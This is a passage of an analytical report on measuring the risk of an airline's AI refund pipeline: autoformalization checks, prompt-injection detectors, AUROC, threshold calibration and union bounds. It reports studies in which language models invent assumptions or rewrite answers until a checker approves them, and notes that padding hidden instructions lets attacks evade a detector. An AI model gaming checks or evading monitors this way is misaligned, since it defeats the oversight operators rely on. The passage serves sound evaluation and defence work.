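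Other problems needed a decision about what the policy meant. The policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway still qualify, and a better translator can't settle that.

The 100 percent result is weak evidence, because a checker that wrongly approved one unsupported answer in ten would still make no errors on 18 of them about 15 percent of the time. The team also held back only about a third of the tests from the correction process. The rise in recall, from 11 to 20 of the 44 valid answers, is more convincing, and it matters to an operator because every valid answer that ARc doesn't approve creates more work.

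### Rewriting answers until they pass

At ARc's recall and the test's mix, the airline would automatically approve about 1,060 requests a day and have about 8,940 left over. An and colleagues suggest giving the solver's feedback to a language model, which rewrites the answer and tries again. On human-corrected policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of "valid" verdicts from 9 to 46 percent.

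The 1.8 percent describes one attempt at one answer. If an answer stays unsupported through every rewrite, and each attempt has an independent 1.8 percent chance of approval, then the chance that at least one of 11 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.018)¹¹ ≈ 18 percent

Real attempts aren't independent. A translator may misread the same phrase every time, in which case retrying adds little. Many rewrites also fix the answer, as intended. But the feedback shows the model what it must change to get approval, and the model could respond by correcting its claim or by adding a convenient premise that the customer never stated.

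Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, saw something similar when they separated translation from proof. A model first translated a problem into logic, then had to prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 invented assumptions in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 cases that the team analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion. On problems where GPT-5 invented assumptions in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, against 1.31 for the others, which suggests that it tended to invent assumptions after failing to prove the result without them. Kim and colleagues found no systematic pattern of this kind when one model did both steps in a single pass.

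Feedback from a proof checker can have the same effect. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7 percent also passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the well-formed translations that failed this check were wrong. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of those additional statements failed the check of meaning.

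When An and colleagues had answers in their main test set rewritten for up to ten rounds, the share that ARc approved rose from 10.5 to 23.6 percent. They then measured ARc's soundness on the final answers, using two other automated judges as the standard of truth. It was 89.9 percent with a panel of three language-model calls and 93.9 percent with a prompt from the FACTS Grounding benchmark. Soundness here is calculated over all final answers, so ARc approved and the judge rejected 10.1 percent of them in the first case and 6.1 percent in the second. Those are about 43 and 26 percent of the answers ARc approved.

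The judges are too unreliable to support those figures. On the original test, the panel had rejected about 68 percent of valid answers and the FACTS prompt about 29 percent. Judges like these could reject that many of ARc's approvals even if every one were correct, so the results do not show how often a rewritten and approved answer is wrong. Human labels do exist for the 14 unanswerable questions. ARc ended up approving an answer to one of them, while three of the other methods approved answers to all 14. ARc's rate of one in 14 is about 7 percent, which is higher than 1.8 percent but rests on a single case.

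Repeated attempts do not always make approvals less reliable. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used two language models to translate Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver compared the two logical versions, and a model repaired the translation if they differed. Before any repair, 258 of 453 translations passed, and a separate program that compares the meaning of texts flagged 15.1 percent of those as having drifted from the original rule. After repair, 378 passed and the flagged share was still 15.1 percent. The program is a rough guide, but its results do not suggest that the extra passes were worse, possibly because the repair prompt described a specific error in meaning instead of just requesting a version that would pass.

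An airline that uses rewriting should therefore test the whole loop and have people label the final answers. It should also count errors per claim, because a customer who can resubmit a refused request also gets extra attempts.

### What agreement between translators can catch

Agreement catches mistakes that differ from one translator to another. If two models translate the park's answer as "entry is not allowed" and a third as "entry is allowed", ARc reports an ambiguity instead of choosing a translation.

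Using three translators works much less well than three independent checks would. With a single translator, ARc wrongly approved 27 of the 558 unsupported answers, or 4.8 percent. Three translators with independent errors would all fail together on about one answer in 9,000, so the test should have produced no false approvals, but it produced ten. The three translations probably share most of the remaining mistakes.

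Some of the improvement also came from approving fewer answers. The single translator approved 344, and requiring agreement cut that to 179. Discarding the same number of approvals at random would have left about 14 of the 27 false ones. Requiring agreement left ten, so it did help to separate right answers from wrong ones, but by less than the fall from 27 suggests.

Translators can make the same mistake. All three of ARc's translators use the same policy model, so a wrong rule in it affects all three. Language models also tend to make similar errors. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge whether translations were faithful, and Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. They caution that this is not independent confirmation.

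A translation can misread the original text and still be internally consistent. In one problem that Kim and colleagues used, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. With a careful translation, the proof needs an extra fact linking Tokyo to the Games. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it already referred to the Games, which made the proof trivial. The formulas were consistent with each other, and a language model acting as judge missed the change.

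### Checking a translation against its source

The round trip that Amrollahi and colleagues used has a related weakness, because its later steps don't use the original sentence. If the first translation drops a condition, an accurate English description of it will also lack the condition, and so will the new formula. The solver then finds that the two formulas match, even though both are wrong. For this reason, Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement "necessary but not sufficient". In a small human check, an annotator found 13 of 14 passing translations fully faithful and one slightly off. The check also rejected faithful translations, which made up eight of the 11 that failed.

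*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares a program's assertions with their translations clause by clause, in both directions, to find anything the translations left out or added. A language model still has to decide whether two clauses match.

The tool in *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation without using a language model as the judge. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the tool can't complete the search, it abstains. Clark and Katz tested it on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them with a single deliberate error, and it classified every pair correctly. The majority vote of three small language models accepted 73 percent of the wrong formulas. An adapted version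 of the clause-by-clause check classified 64 percent of the pairs correctly, although it had reached about 98 percent on an easier benchmark.

Like ARc, the tool achieves its accuracy by leaving many cases undecided. When Clark and Katz allowed a reasoning program to answer only if the tool had certified every sentence in a problem, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5 to 70.2 percent of the questions. The tool also handles only a restricted range of English and uses settings prepared for each subject area. It would probably abstain much more often on refund requests from real customers.

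The tool's few false approvals came from ambiguity. The grammar also allows "some A is not P" to be read as "no A is P", so the tool could certify "no fare is refundable" as a translation of "some fare is not refundable". Clark and Katz describe this reading as coherent but concede that speakers would not normally mean it. An airline would have to count such a certification as an error.

Other checks examine the rules without reference to the source text. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate instructions for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. Ordinary software checks the result for syntax errors, conflicts and rules with no effect, and a language model judges whether the meaning is right. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of medical-records agents doing ordinary tasks, and the translated rules blocked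 253 of the 259 runs that tried to change a record. They attribute this to covering more of the written policy than earlier hand-written rules did. That may be so, but a translation that wrongly prohibited every change would have blocked all 259. The test does not measure how much useful work the rules still allow, so it has the same gap as measuring soundness without recall.

Better translators may help more than better checks. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, one of their two judges, accepted its own translations of only 21 percent of the statements when it had one attempt at each and no tools. When it judged translations by the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 83 percent for each. Reviewers attributed only four of the newer models' 54 rejected translations to translation errors, and most of the others to the judge. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so they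 may have undercounted the translation errors. Still, when a judge is weaker than the translator, most of the translations it rejects will be good. ARc's rates, first published in 2025, may likewise understate what the same design could achieve with current models, but an operator would have to measure the new rates before claiming them.

None of these methods checks whether the source text is true. If a fraudster hides a sentence in the source text, three excellent translators will agree on a faithful translation of it, so the airline relies on its detector to catch the sentence.

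## What an AUROC score says about a detector's errors

The airline's detector has an AUROC of 0.95 but misses 36 percent of hostile requests at its current threshold. Both figures can be right because AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks texts.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors each score the same nine texts, four of them hostile and five safe. Ranked from the highest score to the lowest, the texts come out like this:

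| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | hostile | hostile | hostile | safe | safe | safe | safe | hostile | safe |
| Detector B | safe | hostile | hostile | hostile | hostile | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Four hostile texts and five safe ones form 20 pairs of one hostile and one safe text. Detector A scores three hostile texts above all five safe ones and the fourth above only one, so it puts 16 pairs in the right order. Detector B scores each hostile text above four safe ones, which also makes 16. Both have an AUROC of 16/20, or 0.80.

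An operator who can't accept any false alarms has to set the threshold above the highest-scoring safe text. Detector A then catches three of the four hostile texts and detector B catches none. If the operator can accept one false alarm in five, detector B catches all four and detector A still catches three.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these options at once by plotting the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves down from the highest score. Detector A's curve starts at 75 percent detection and reaches 100 percent only when the false-alarm rate reaches 80 percent. Detector B's curve stays at zero until the false-alarm rate reaches 20 percent, then jumps to 100. AUROC is the area under this curve. Sameni (2025) proves in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* that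 this area equals the chance of ranking a random pair correctly.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all safe traffic, but an operator uses only one. In *PIDS-Bench*, for example, one detector scored 0.9985 and another 0.9979 on a related measure that also covers all thresholds. When the comparison covered only false-alarm rates below 10 percent, the second detector scored higher, 0.937 to 0.850.

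AUROC also doesn't depend on the base rate, because the curve uses separate rates for hostile and safe texts and stays the same whatever their proportions. Nor does an AUROC show whether the scored items were single steps, messages or whole tasks, or whether the scores arrived early enough to help. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied monitors for a fault in which a language model repeats itself until it hits a length limit. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the limit gets an almost perfect AUROC, but it can't give a warning before the repetition starts. Similarly, a detector that recognises hostile requests after the airline has paid the refund could have the same AUROC as one that recognises them before.

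### The detection rate that AUROC guarantees

AUROC does put a limit on how bad a detector can be. Let *A* be the AUROC, *α* the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, and *d* the detection rate there. The ROC curve never falls as the false-alarm rate rises, so to the left of *α* it is no higher than *d*, and to the right it is no higher than 1. The area under it therefore fits inside two rectangles, one of width *α* and height *d*, the other of width 1 − *α* and height 1:

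*A* ≤ *αd* + (1 − *α*)

Solving for *d* gives

*d* ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*)/*α*

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With an AUROC of 0.957 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the detector must catch at least 1 − 0.043/0.05, or 14 percent, of unsafe cases.

| AUROC | Guaranteed detection at 10% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.957 | 57% | 14% | 0% |
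| 0.99 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The guarantee no longer holds when *α* is at most 1 − *A*. Detector B, for example, has an AUROC of 0.80 rather than 1 only because one safe text in five outranks every hostile one. The detector can't catch any hostile text unless the operator accepts that false alarm.

The airline's detector is exactly at this limit, with 1 − *A* and *α* both at 0.05, so its AUROC doesn't guarantee that it detects anything. Sameni also gives an upper bound, which works out as *d* ≤ *A*/(1 − *α*). For the airline that is 100 percent, so the AUROC doesn't rule out perfect detection either. Someone who knows only the AUROC and the false-alarm rate therefore knows nothing for certain about how many hostile requests get through.

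Most real detectors do better than the worst case, but estimating how much better from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If hostile and safe scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 means 50 percent detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. With the same AUROC and false-alarm rate, detection is 16 percent if the hostile scores are half as spread out as the safe ones, and 75 percent if they are twice as spread out. So even an engineer who assumes bell curves would have to measure the spreads, and could use the same data to measure the detection rate directly.

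### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined how well AUROC predicts the performance of activation monitors, which calculate a risk score from a language model's internal values as it processes text. The audit covered four prediction tasks. For each, Gao used separate calibration data to look for thresholds that would keep false alarms below 5 and 10 percent, then applied them unchanged to the test data. These are the results for monitors that combined internal values with features of the text:

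| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | 5% threshold: false alarms | 5% threshold: detected | 10% threshold: false alarms | 10% threshold: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| A model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| An agent will fail its task | 0.871 | none set | none set | none set | none set |

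The high-stakes monitor's AUROC of 0.957 guarantees that it detects at least 14 percent of its targets at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Its threshold turned out much stricter, with false alarms on only 0.7 percent of ordinary inputs, and at that rate the AUROC guarantees no minimum detection rate. The monitor still detected 64 percent of its targets. A monitor that used only the text had a similar AUROC of 0.940 but detected just 38 percent.

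Another monitor in the planted-instruction test had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5 percent threshold. The agent attempted each case ten times. The AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection rate is calculated per case. A case counts as detected if at least one unsafe attempt scores above the threshold, and as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt does. To keep false alarms rare, the threshold must therefore be at least as high as every safe attempt's score in almost every case, which makes unsafe attempts harder to catch.

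The result shows that a monitor can score well per attempt and still be useless per case. It doesn't show a monitor with a per-case AUROC of 0.922 detecting nothing, although the formula allows that at false-alarm rates up to 7.8 percent. Gao labels the test "support-insufficient" because it had only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 he had required in advance.

With ten attempts per case, a text-only monitor detected 5 percent of unsafe cases at its 5 percent threshold. With one attempt it detected 36 percent, though there were only 14 unsafe cases. Gao presents the ten-attempt version as a stress test for systems that retry tasks, so it doesn't predict what would happen in a system that tries once.

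Thresholds can also fail to keep false alarms within the limit. In the same test, three monitors with per-case AUROCs near 0.80 had thresholds meant to allow at most 10 percent false alarms, but they produced 18.7 to 20.0 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Gao calculates that a rate as high as the lowest of these would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time if the test cases resembled the calibration cases. The test used different user tasks, which was probably enough to change the scores.

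The monitor with the highest AUROC can be the worse choice. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10 percent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent threshold it detected more refusals (81 percent instead of 78) with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and Gao obtained it after seeing the test data. A similar attempt for the 5 percent threshold reduced detection from 72 to 57 percent.

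### From one step to a whole task

False alarms accumulate over the steps of a task, as false approvals do over repeated rewrites. If each of *n* independent steps has a false-alarm rate of *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5 percent per step, that is 40 percent over ten steps and 64 percent over twenty. If the steps are not independent, the ten-step figure could be anywhere from 5 percent, if the same tasks trigger a false alarm at every step, to 50 percent, if no task triggers more than one.

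Liu's tests of prompt-injection detectors suggest that treating false alarms as independent is sometimes a good approximation. The harmless tasks had about 3.5 tool outputs on average. One detector flagged 3.2 percent of outputs and would have stopped 10.3 percent of these tasks, close to the 11 percent the formula predicts. Another flagged 29.5 percent of outputs and would have stopped 60 percent of the tasks, less than the predicted 70 percent, probably because its false alarms clustered in certain tasks.

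When a detector scores very small units, a false-alarm rate that sounds tolerable can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. Rashidi (2026), *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. At ten frames per second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. Even when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, where the AUROC averaged 0.70, catching 90 percent of the unusual frames produced a median of about 26,000 false alarms an hour.

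At the airline, a harmless customer who makes five requests in a session has a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the requests are independent. Under the same assumption, a fraudster who sends five different hostile requests, each with a 36 percent chance of getting past the detector, has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through. Sending the same text five times would probably achieve little, since the detector would give it the same score each time.

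### Why certifying a 5 percent limit takes 59 safe cases

Choosing a threshold that flags 5 percent of a sample of safe texts may not limit false alarms to 5 percent. If the sample happens to contain too few high-scoring texts, the threshold will be too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that classifiers set this way are likely to have error rates well above the limit.

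A more cautious operator sets the threshold at the highest score in the sample and flags only texts that score above it. This threshold is too low only if every text in the sample comes from the lower-scoring 95 percent of safe traffic. With *m* independent texts, the chance of that is 0.95 to the power *m*, which is 5.1 percent for 58 texts and 4.8 percent for 59. So 59 is the smallest sample that can certify a 5 percent limit with 95 percent confidence. For a limit *α* and an accepted chance of error *δ*, the requirement is

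*m* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

At the same confidence, a 10 percent limit on false alarms requires 29 safe cases and a 1 percent limit requires 299. Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for the monitor that predicted task failure, too few for either limit, so Gao set no threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor never raises an alarm, so it produces no false alarms but also catches no failures.

Meeting the minimum sample size does not guarantee good detection, and a small sample tends to make detection worse because the highest of 59 scores is a strict threshold. For the 5 percent limit, Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 safe cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. The high-stakes monitor had only 69 cases, so its threshold had to be the highest score, which helps explain why it gave so few false alarms. With more calibration data, its threshold could probably have been lower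 and its detection rate higher.

The cases must be independent and must resemble the traffic the detector will see. Fifty-nine messages from six customers don't count as 59 independent cases. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, encountered both problems with software that finds cars in laser scans of the road. They set thresholds to limit the share of accepted detections that were wrong. When they counted every scan as independent, some thresholds chosen in clear weather exceeded the limit in rain, although the AUROC had not fallen. But successive scans in a recording are similar, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit. Neither of their two public datasets then had enough recordings to certify any of the limits.

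### How many alarms are real

Of the airline's 559 flags a day, 495 are false alarms and 64, or 11.4 percent, are real.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula for this share that shows what would improve it. If *π* is the hostile share of traffic and *LR* is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = 1 / (1 + (1 − *π*)/(*π* × *LR*))

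The ratio of the airline's detection rate to its false-alarm rate is 0.64/0.05, or 12.8. When one request in a hundred is hostile, that ratio must be at least 99 for at least half the flags to be correct. The airline would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.65 percent while still catching as many hostile requests. Pollanen developed this argument for tools that courts use to predict violent crime, and proved that rescaling the scores into accurate probabilities doesn't help. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the available trade-offs between detection and false alarms stay the same.

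With the airline's error rates held fixed, the hostile share of traffic has a large effect:

| Hostile share of 10,000 requests | Hostile, flagged | Hostile, missed | Ordinary, flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 500 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 64 | 36 | 495 | 11.4% |
| 10% | 640 | 360 | 450 | 58.7% |
| 30% | 1,920 | 1,080 | 350 | 84.6% |

As attacks become more common, a larger share of flags are real, but more attacks also succeed. An airline that judged its detector by that share would think the detector was improving during an attack.

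The 36 missed requests are 36 percent of hostile requests, 0.36 percent of all requests, and 0.38 percent of the requests that the detector doesn't flag. A vendor could truthfully say that 99.6 percent of unflagged requests are safe, but 99 percent of all requests were safe to begin with.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports two versions of a monitor with nearly equal AUROCs but very different false alarm rates. The versions used the same instructions with different language models, and had AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.934. With the monitor's standard decision rule, they detected 90 and 88 percent of hijacked sessions, but one wrongly flagged 17.3 percent of harmless sessions and the other 3.8 percent. If 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, about one flag in ten would be real for the version with more false alarms,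 and about one in three for the other.

The share of flags that are real also depends on the type of safe traffic. Another detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2 percent attack rate, 11.7 percent of its flags would be real if all the safe sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9 percent if they were all chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. A harmless refund customer who writes "please ignore my previous email" is probably more likely to set off an alarm than one who just sends a booking number. An airline that gets many messages like the first could have far more than 495 false alarms a day.

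False alarms can let hostile requests through indirectly, by affecting the clerk who reviews the flags. The 64 hostile requests the detector catches are stopped only if the clerk also recognises them. When eight of every nine flags are wrong, the clerk may start approving flagged requests too quickly. If the clerk wrongly approved one in ten of those 64, about six more hostile requests would get through each day, for a total of 42.

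### The figures a combined claim needs

For a combined claim, the airline needs the detector's error rates at the threshold it actually uses, along with some facts about its own traffic and procedures:

| Figure | The airline's value |
|---|---|
| Detector version and threshold | the ones in use, fixed before the test |
| Miss rate per hostile request | 36%, with an upper bound |
| False-alarm rate per ordinary request | 5%, or 23% per five-request session |
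| Hostile share of traffic | at most 1% |
| Share of flagged hostile requests that the clerk approves | not yet measured |
| Time of the alarm | before payment |

The upper bound on the miss rate depends on the number of independent test attacks. If the 36 percent miss rate came from 100 attacks, the true rate could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 attacks, the bound would be about 39 percent.

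Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, propose a way to estimate an upper bound on a classifier's miss rate from its scores, so that engineers can use the bound in a conventional safety analysis. For a breast cancer classifier that missed 0.8 percent of malignant samples in testing, they got an upper bound of 6.4 percent. The method assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. The malignant samples' scores did, but the benign samples' scores did not, and they call the corresponding bound on false alarms unreliable. Counting misses in a large enough set of independent attacks avoids the assumption of normality.

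Every bound of this kind applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, one of Liu's detectors caught 95.1 percent of injected instructions on a benchmark whose material had appeared in its training data, but only 2.1 percent on a benchmark of AI agents. An attacker can also lower the detection rate deliberately. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text in each attack, the share caught by the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 fell from 77 to 3 percent. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent, but trying padding takes an attacker almost no effort.

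For traffic that resembles the test, the detector's misses come to 36 a day, or 45 with the upper bound from 100 test attacks, not counting any mistakes by the clerk. The airline can add either figure to the translator's 60 false approvals a day because they have the same unit.

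## Adding up the risks when every part must work

The airline's translator wrongly approves 60 requests a day, and its detector misses 36 hostile ones. That makes 96 bad requests if no request involves both failures, and fewer if some do, so the airline can say "at most 96" without knowing how many involve both. This is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances.

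### The union bound

For two failures A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The sum counts cases with both failures twice, and the subtraction corrects for that. Leaving out the correction can only make the total too high. To include a third failure, treat "A or B" as one event and repeat the step. With failure probabilities f₁ to fₙ,

P(at least one failure) ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

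If part *i* works with probability pᵢ = 1 − fᵢ, the same rule in terms of success is

P(all *n* parts work) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (*n* − 1)

If three parts each work 99 percent of the time, all three work together at least 97 percent of the time, because their 1 percent failure rates add up to a combined risk of at most 3 percent. If the failure rates add up to more than 100 percent, the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

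The derivation does not require the failures to be independent. The bound holds even if they share a cause or one rules out another.

It is also the best bound available from the separate rates alone. If the first 60 of the day's 10,000 requests are mistranslated and the next 36 are missed attacks, both rates are correct and the total is exactly 96. Someone who claims a lower total must know more about how the failures overlap. If all 36 missed attacks are among the 60 mistranslations, the total is 60, so the rates alone put the total between 60 and 96.

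In *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, Salako (2025) proves the general case with a similar picture. He lays the events along a line of length 1 and rearranges them until they reach the bound. His formulas cover systems that need at least *k* of their *n* parts to work, and when *k* equals *n* the formula reduces to the one above.

### When multiplying is justified

If the failures are independent, the chance that every part works is the product of the separate success rates. For the translator and detector, that is 0.994 × 0.9964, which means 95.8 bad requests a day instead of 96. The difference is about one request every five days, which is too small to justify an assumption that nobody has tested.

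The gap between the product of the parts' success rates and the union bound grows with more parts or higher failure rates. If ten independent parts each work 95 percent of the time, the product gives about a 60 percent chance that all of them work, while the union bound guarantees only 50 percent. If the parts are not independent, the true chance could be as low as 50 percent, and in that case the product would overstate safety.

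*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) proves that the probabilities can be multiplied when each component has its own random inputs, independent of the other's. If two such components meet their guarantees with probabilities of at least β₁ and β₂, then both do so with a probability of at least β₁ × β₂. The theorem does not apply to the airline's translator and detector because they read the same message. A long message with odd formatting might well make both fail.

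### The airline's total

Before adding, the airline has to express each risk as a share of all requests, so it uses 0.36 percent for the detector and not the miss rate of 36 percent. The 0.1 percent doubt about the proof is already an upper limit on the chance that the engine mishandles a randomly chosen request. The total is

0.6 + 0.36 + 0.1 = 1.06 percent

For someone who doesn't know whether the proof fits the deployed engine, these three failures can add at most this much to the chance of a wrongful payment on one request.

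The airline should expect up to 96 bad requests a day if the proof fits, but as many as 10,000 a day could go wrong if it doesn't. The total is not a forecast of 106 bad requests a day, because the doubt about the proof is not a daily error rate.

The two kinds of risk also grow differently over time:

| Period | Mistranslations and missed attacks | Doubt about the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One request | at most 0.96% | 0.1% |
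| Session of five requests | at most 4.8% of sessions | 0.1% |
| Day of 10,000 requests | up to 96 expected | 0.1% chance of a fault that could affect all 10,000 |
| Year, engine unchanged | up to 35,040 expected | 0.1% chance of a fault that could affect all 3.65 million |
| Year, rules updated weekly | up to 35,040 expected | at most a 5.2% chance of at least one faulty version |

The session total is 4.9 percent, which counts the doubt about the proof only once because all five requests go through the same engine. Multiplying 1.06 percent by five would count that doubt five times and give 5.3 percent.

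Even 4.9 percent may be too high. The calculation above allows 1.8 percent (five times 0.36 percent) for missed attacks, but if all the hostile requests come from 1 percent of sessions, missed attacks can affect at most 1 percent of sessions.

Over a year, the chance of at least one failure is no longer a useful figure. The sum for mistranslations and missed attacks passes 100 percent after 105 requests, or about 15 minutes of traffic. The expected number of failures is more informative, and expected numbers can be added whether or not the failures are independent.

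For the 52 weekly rule updates, the union bound gives 5.2 percent. Unlike the earlier estimate of about 5 percent, this bound holds even if the updates aren't independent.

### Contracts between the parts

The engine's proof holds only if the statements it receives are true. Engineers describe conditional promises of this kind as assume–guarantee contracts. A contract has an assumption A about a component's inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee G about its behaviour. In Delahaye and Caillaud's notation, a component with possible behaviours M satisfies the contract if

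M ∩ A ⊆ G

While the assumption holds, the component can do only what the guarantee allows. If the assumption fails, the contract permits any behaviour.

They developed their probabilistic version for industries such as aerospace and car making, where manufacturers buy whole subsystems from suppliers. A manufacturer can specify how certain inputs vary at random and ask for a component that keeps its guarantee in, say, 90 percent of runs. Other inputs have no probabilities, and a run succeeds only if the component would keep its guarantee whatever values they took. An attacker's message is arguably an input of this second kind, but using the airline's miss rate means treating each attack as a random draw from attacks like those in the test.

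The airline's contracts might look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and clerk | At most 1% of requests are hostile, and attacks resemble the tested ones | No hidden instruction gets through | 0.36% of requests |
| Translator | The text has no hidden instructions | The logical statements match the text | 0.6% of requests lead to a false approval |
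| Engine | The statements are true, and every refund passes through the engine | Every approved refund follows the rules | 0.1% doubt about the proof |

If the translator records a cancellation that never happened, the engine's assumption is false for that request, and the engine's theorem no longer guarantees a correct decision. The 0.6 percent already includes such requests as possible wrongful payments.

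The table also has a gap, because the translator is only meant to produce statements that match the text, but the engine's approvals are correct only if those statements are true. Suppose a customer lies and writes in plain words that the airline cancelled the flight. The message has no hidden instruction for the detector to find, the translator renders it faithfully, and the engine approves the refund. None of the three figures in the 1.06 percent covers this case. If one request in 200 contained such a lie, there could be another 50 wrongful refunds a day, more than the detector's misses. The airline could close the gap by checking the flight in its own records, or add a fourth figure to the sum.

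The same kind of gap can appear in systems that require a proof for every action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program called the Airlock, which carries out an agent's tool call only if the agent supplies a valid proof that the call respects an agreed contract. In the paper's example, a travel agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and both parties agree to treat its ratings as true. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating, and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating, and the model gives the hotel a 5, which is too low.

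If the model had wrongly given that hotel an 8, the agent could have proved that the booking met the rating rule. The theorem is about recorded ratings, so a claim that the family will get a suitable hotel must add the model's error rate. But the agent can't keep asking until the model makes a mistake, because the system records each rating and returns the same one when the agent asks again about the same evidence.

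### Using conditional probabilities

An airline that knows how its failures overlap can get a lower total. The chain rule of probability gives the exact chance that all the parts work:

P(A, B and C all work) = P(A works) × P(B works given A works) × P(C works given A and B work)

This calculation doesn't assume that the parts are independent, because each later factor is conditional on the earlier parts working. Suppose the airline finds that 16 of its 36 missed attacks are also among the 60 false approvals, because the hidden text misled the translator. Then only 20 of the other 9,940 requests contain a missed attack. The chance that both parts work is 0.994 × (1 − 20/9,940), or 99.2 percent, and the daily total falls from 96 to 80.

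Conditions can also separate provable cases from those that need testing. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for an automatic braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow in the air. The third reading comes from a camera, which has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the median must be too, however wrong the camera is.

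The team could therefore prove accuracy in those conditions and use all its tests on the others. If the others made up 30 percent of driving, for example, and testing showed a failure rate there of at most 1 percent, the overall rate would be at most 0.3 percent. In their case studies, Vin and colleagues got stronger guarantees this way than by testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. Their tool also records which evidence supports each guarantee. The proof here depends on what the manufacturers promise, so if a sensor turns out worse than promised, an engineer can use this record to find every claim that relied on it.

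### Three layers for an AI agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chain of contracts for agents built on language models. Its example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | Example |
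|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | The plan fits the instruction, policy and ethical rules | Rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on |
| Operational | Once sensor data arrive | The robot acts only in conditions it is certified for | Blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
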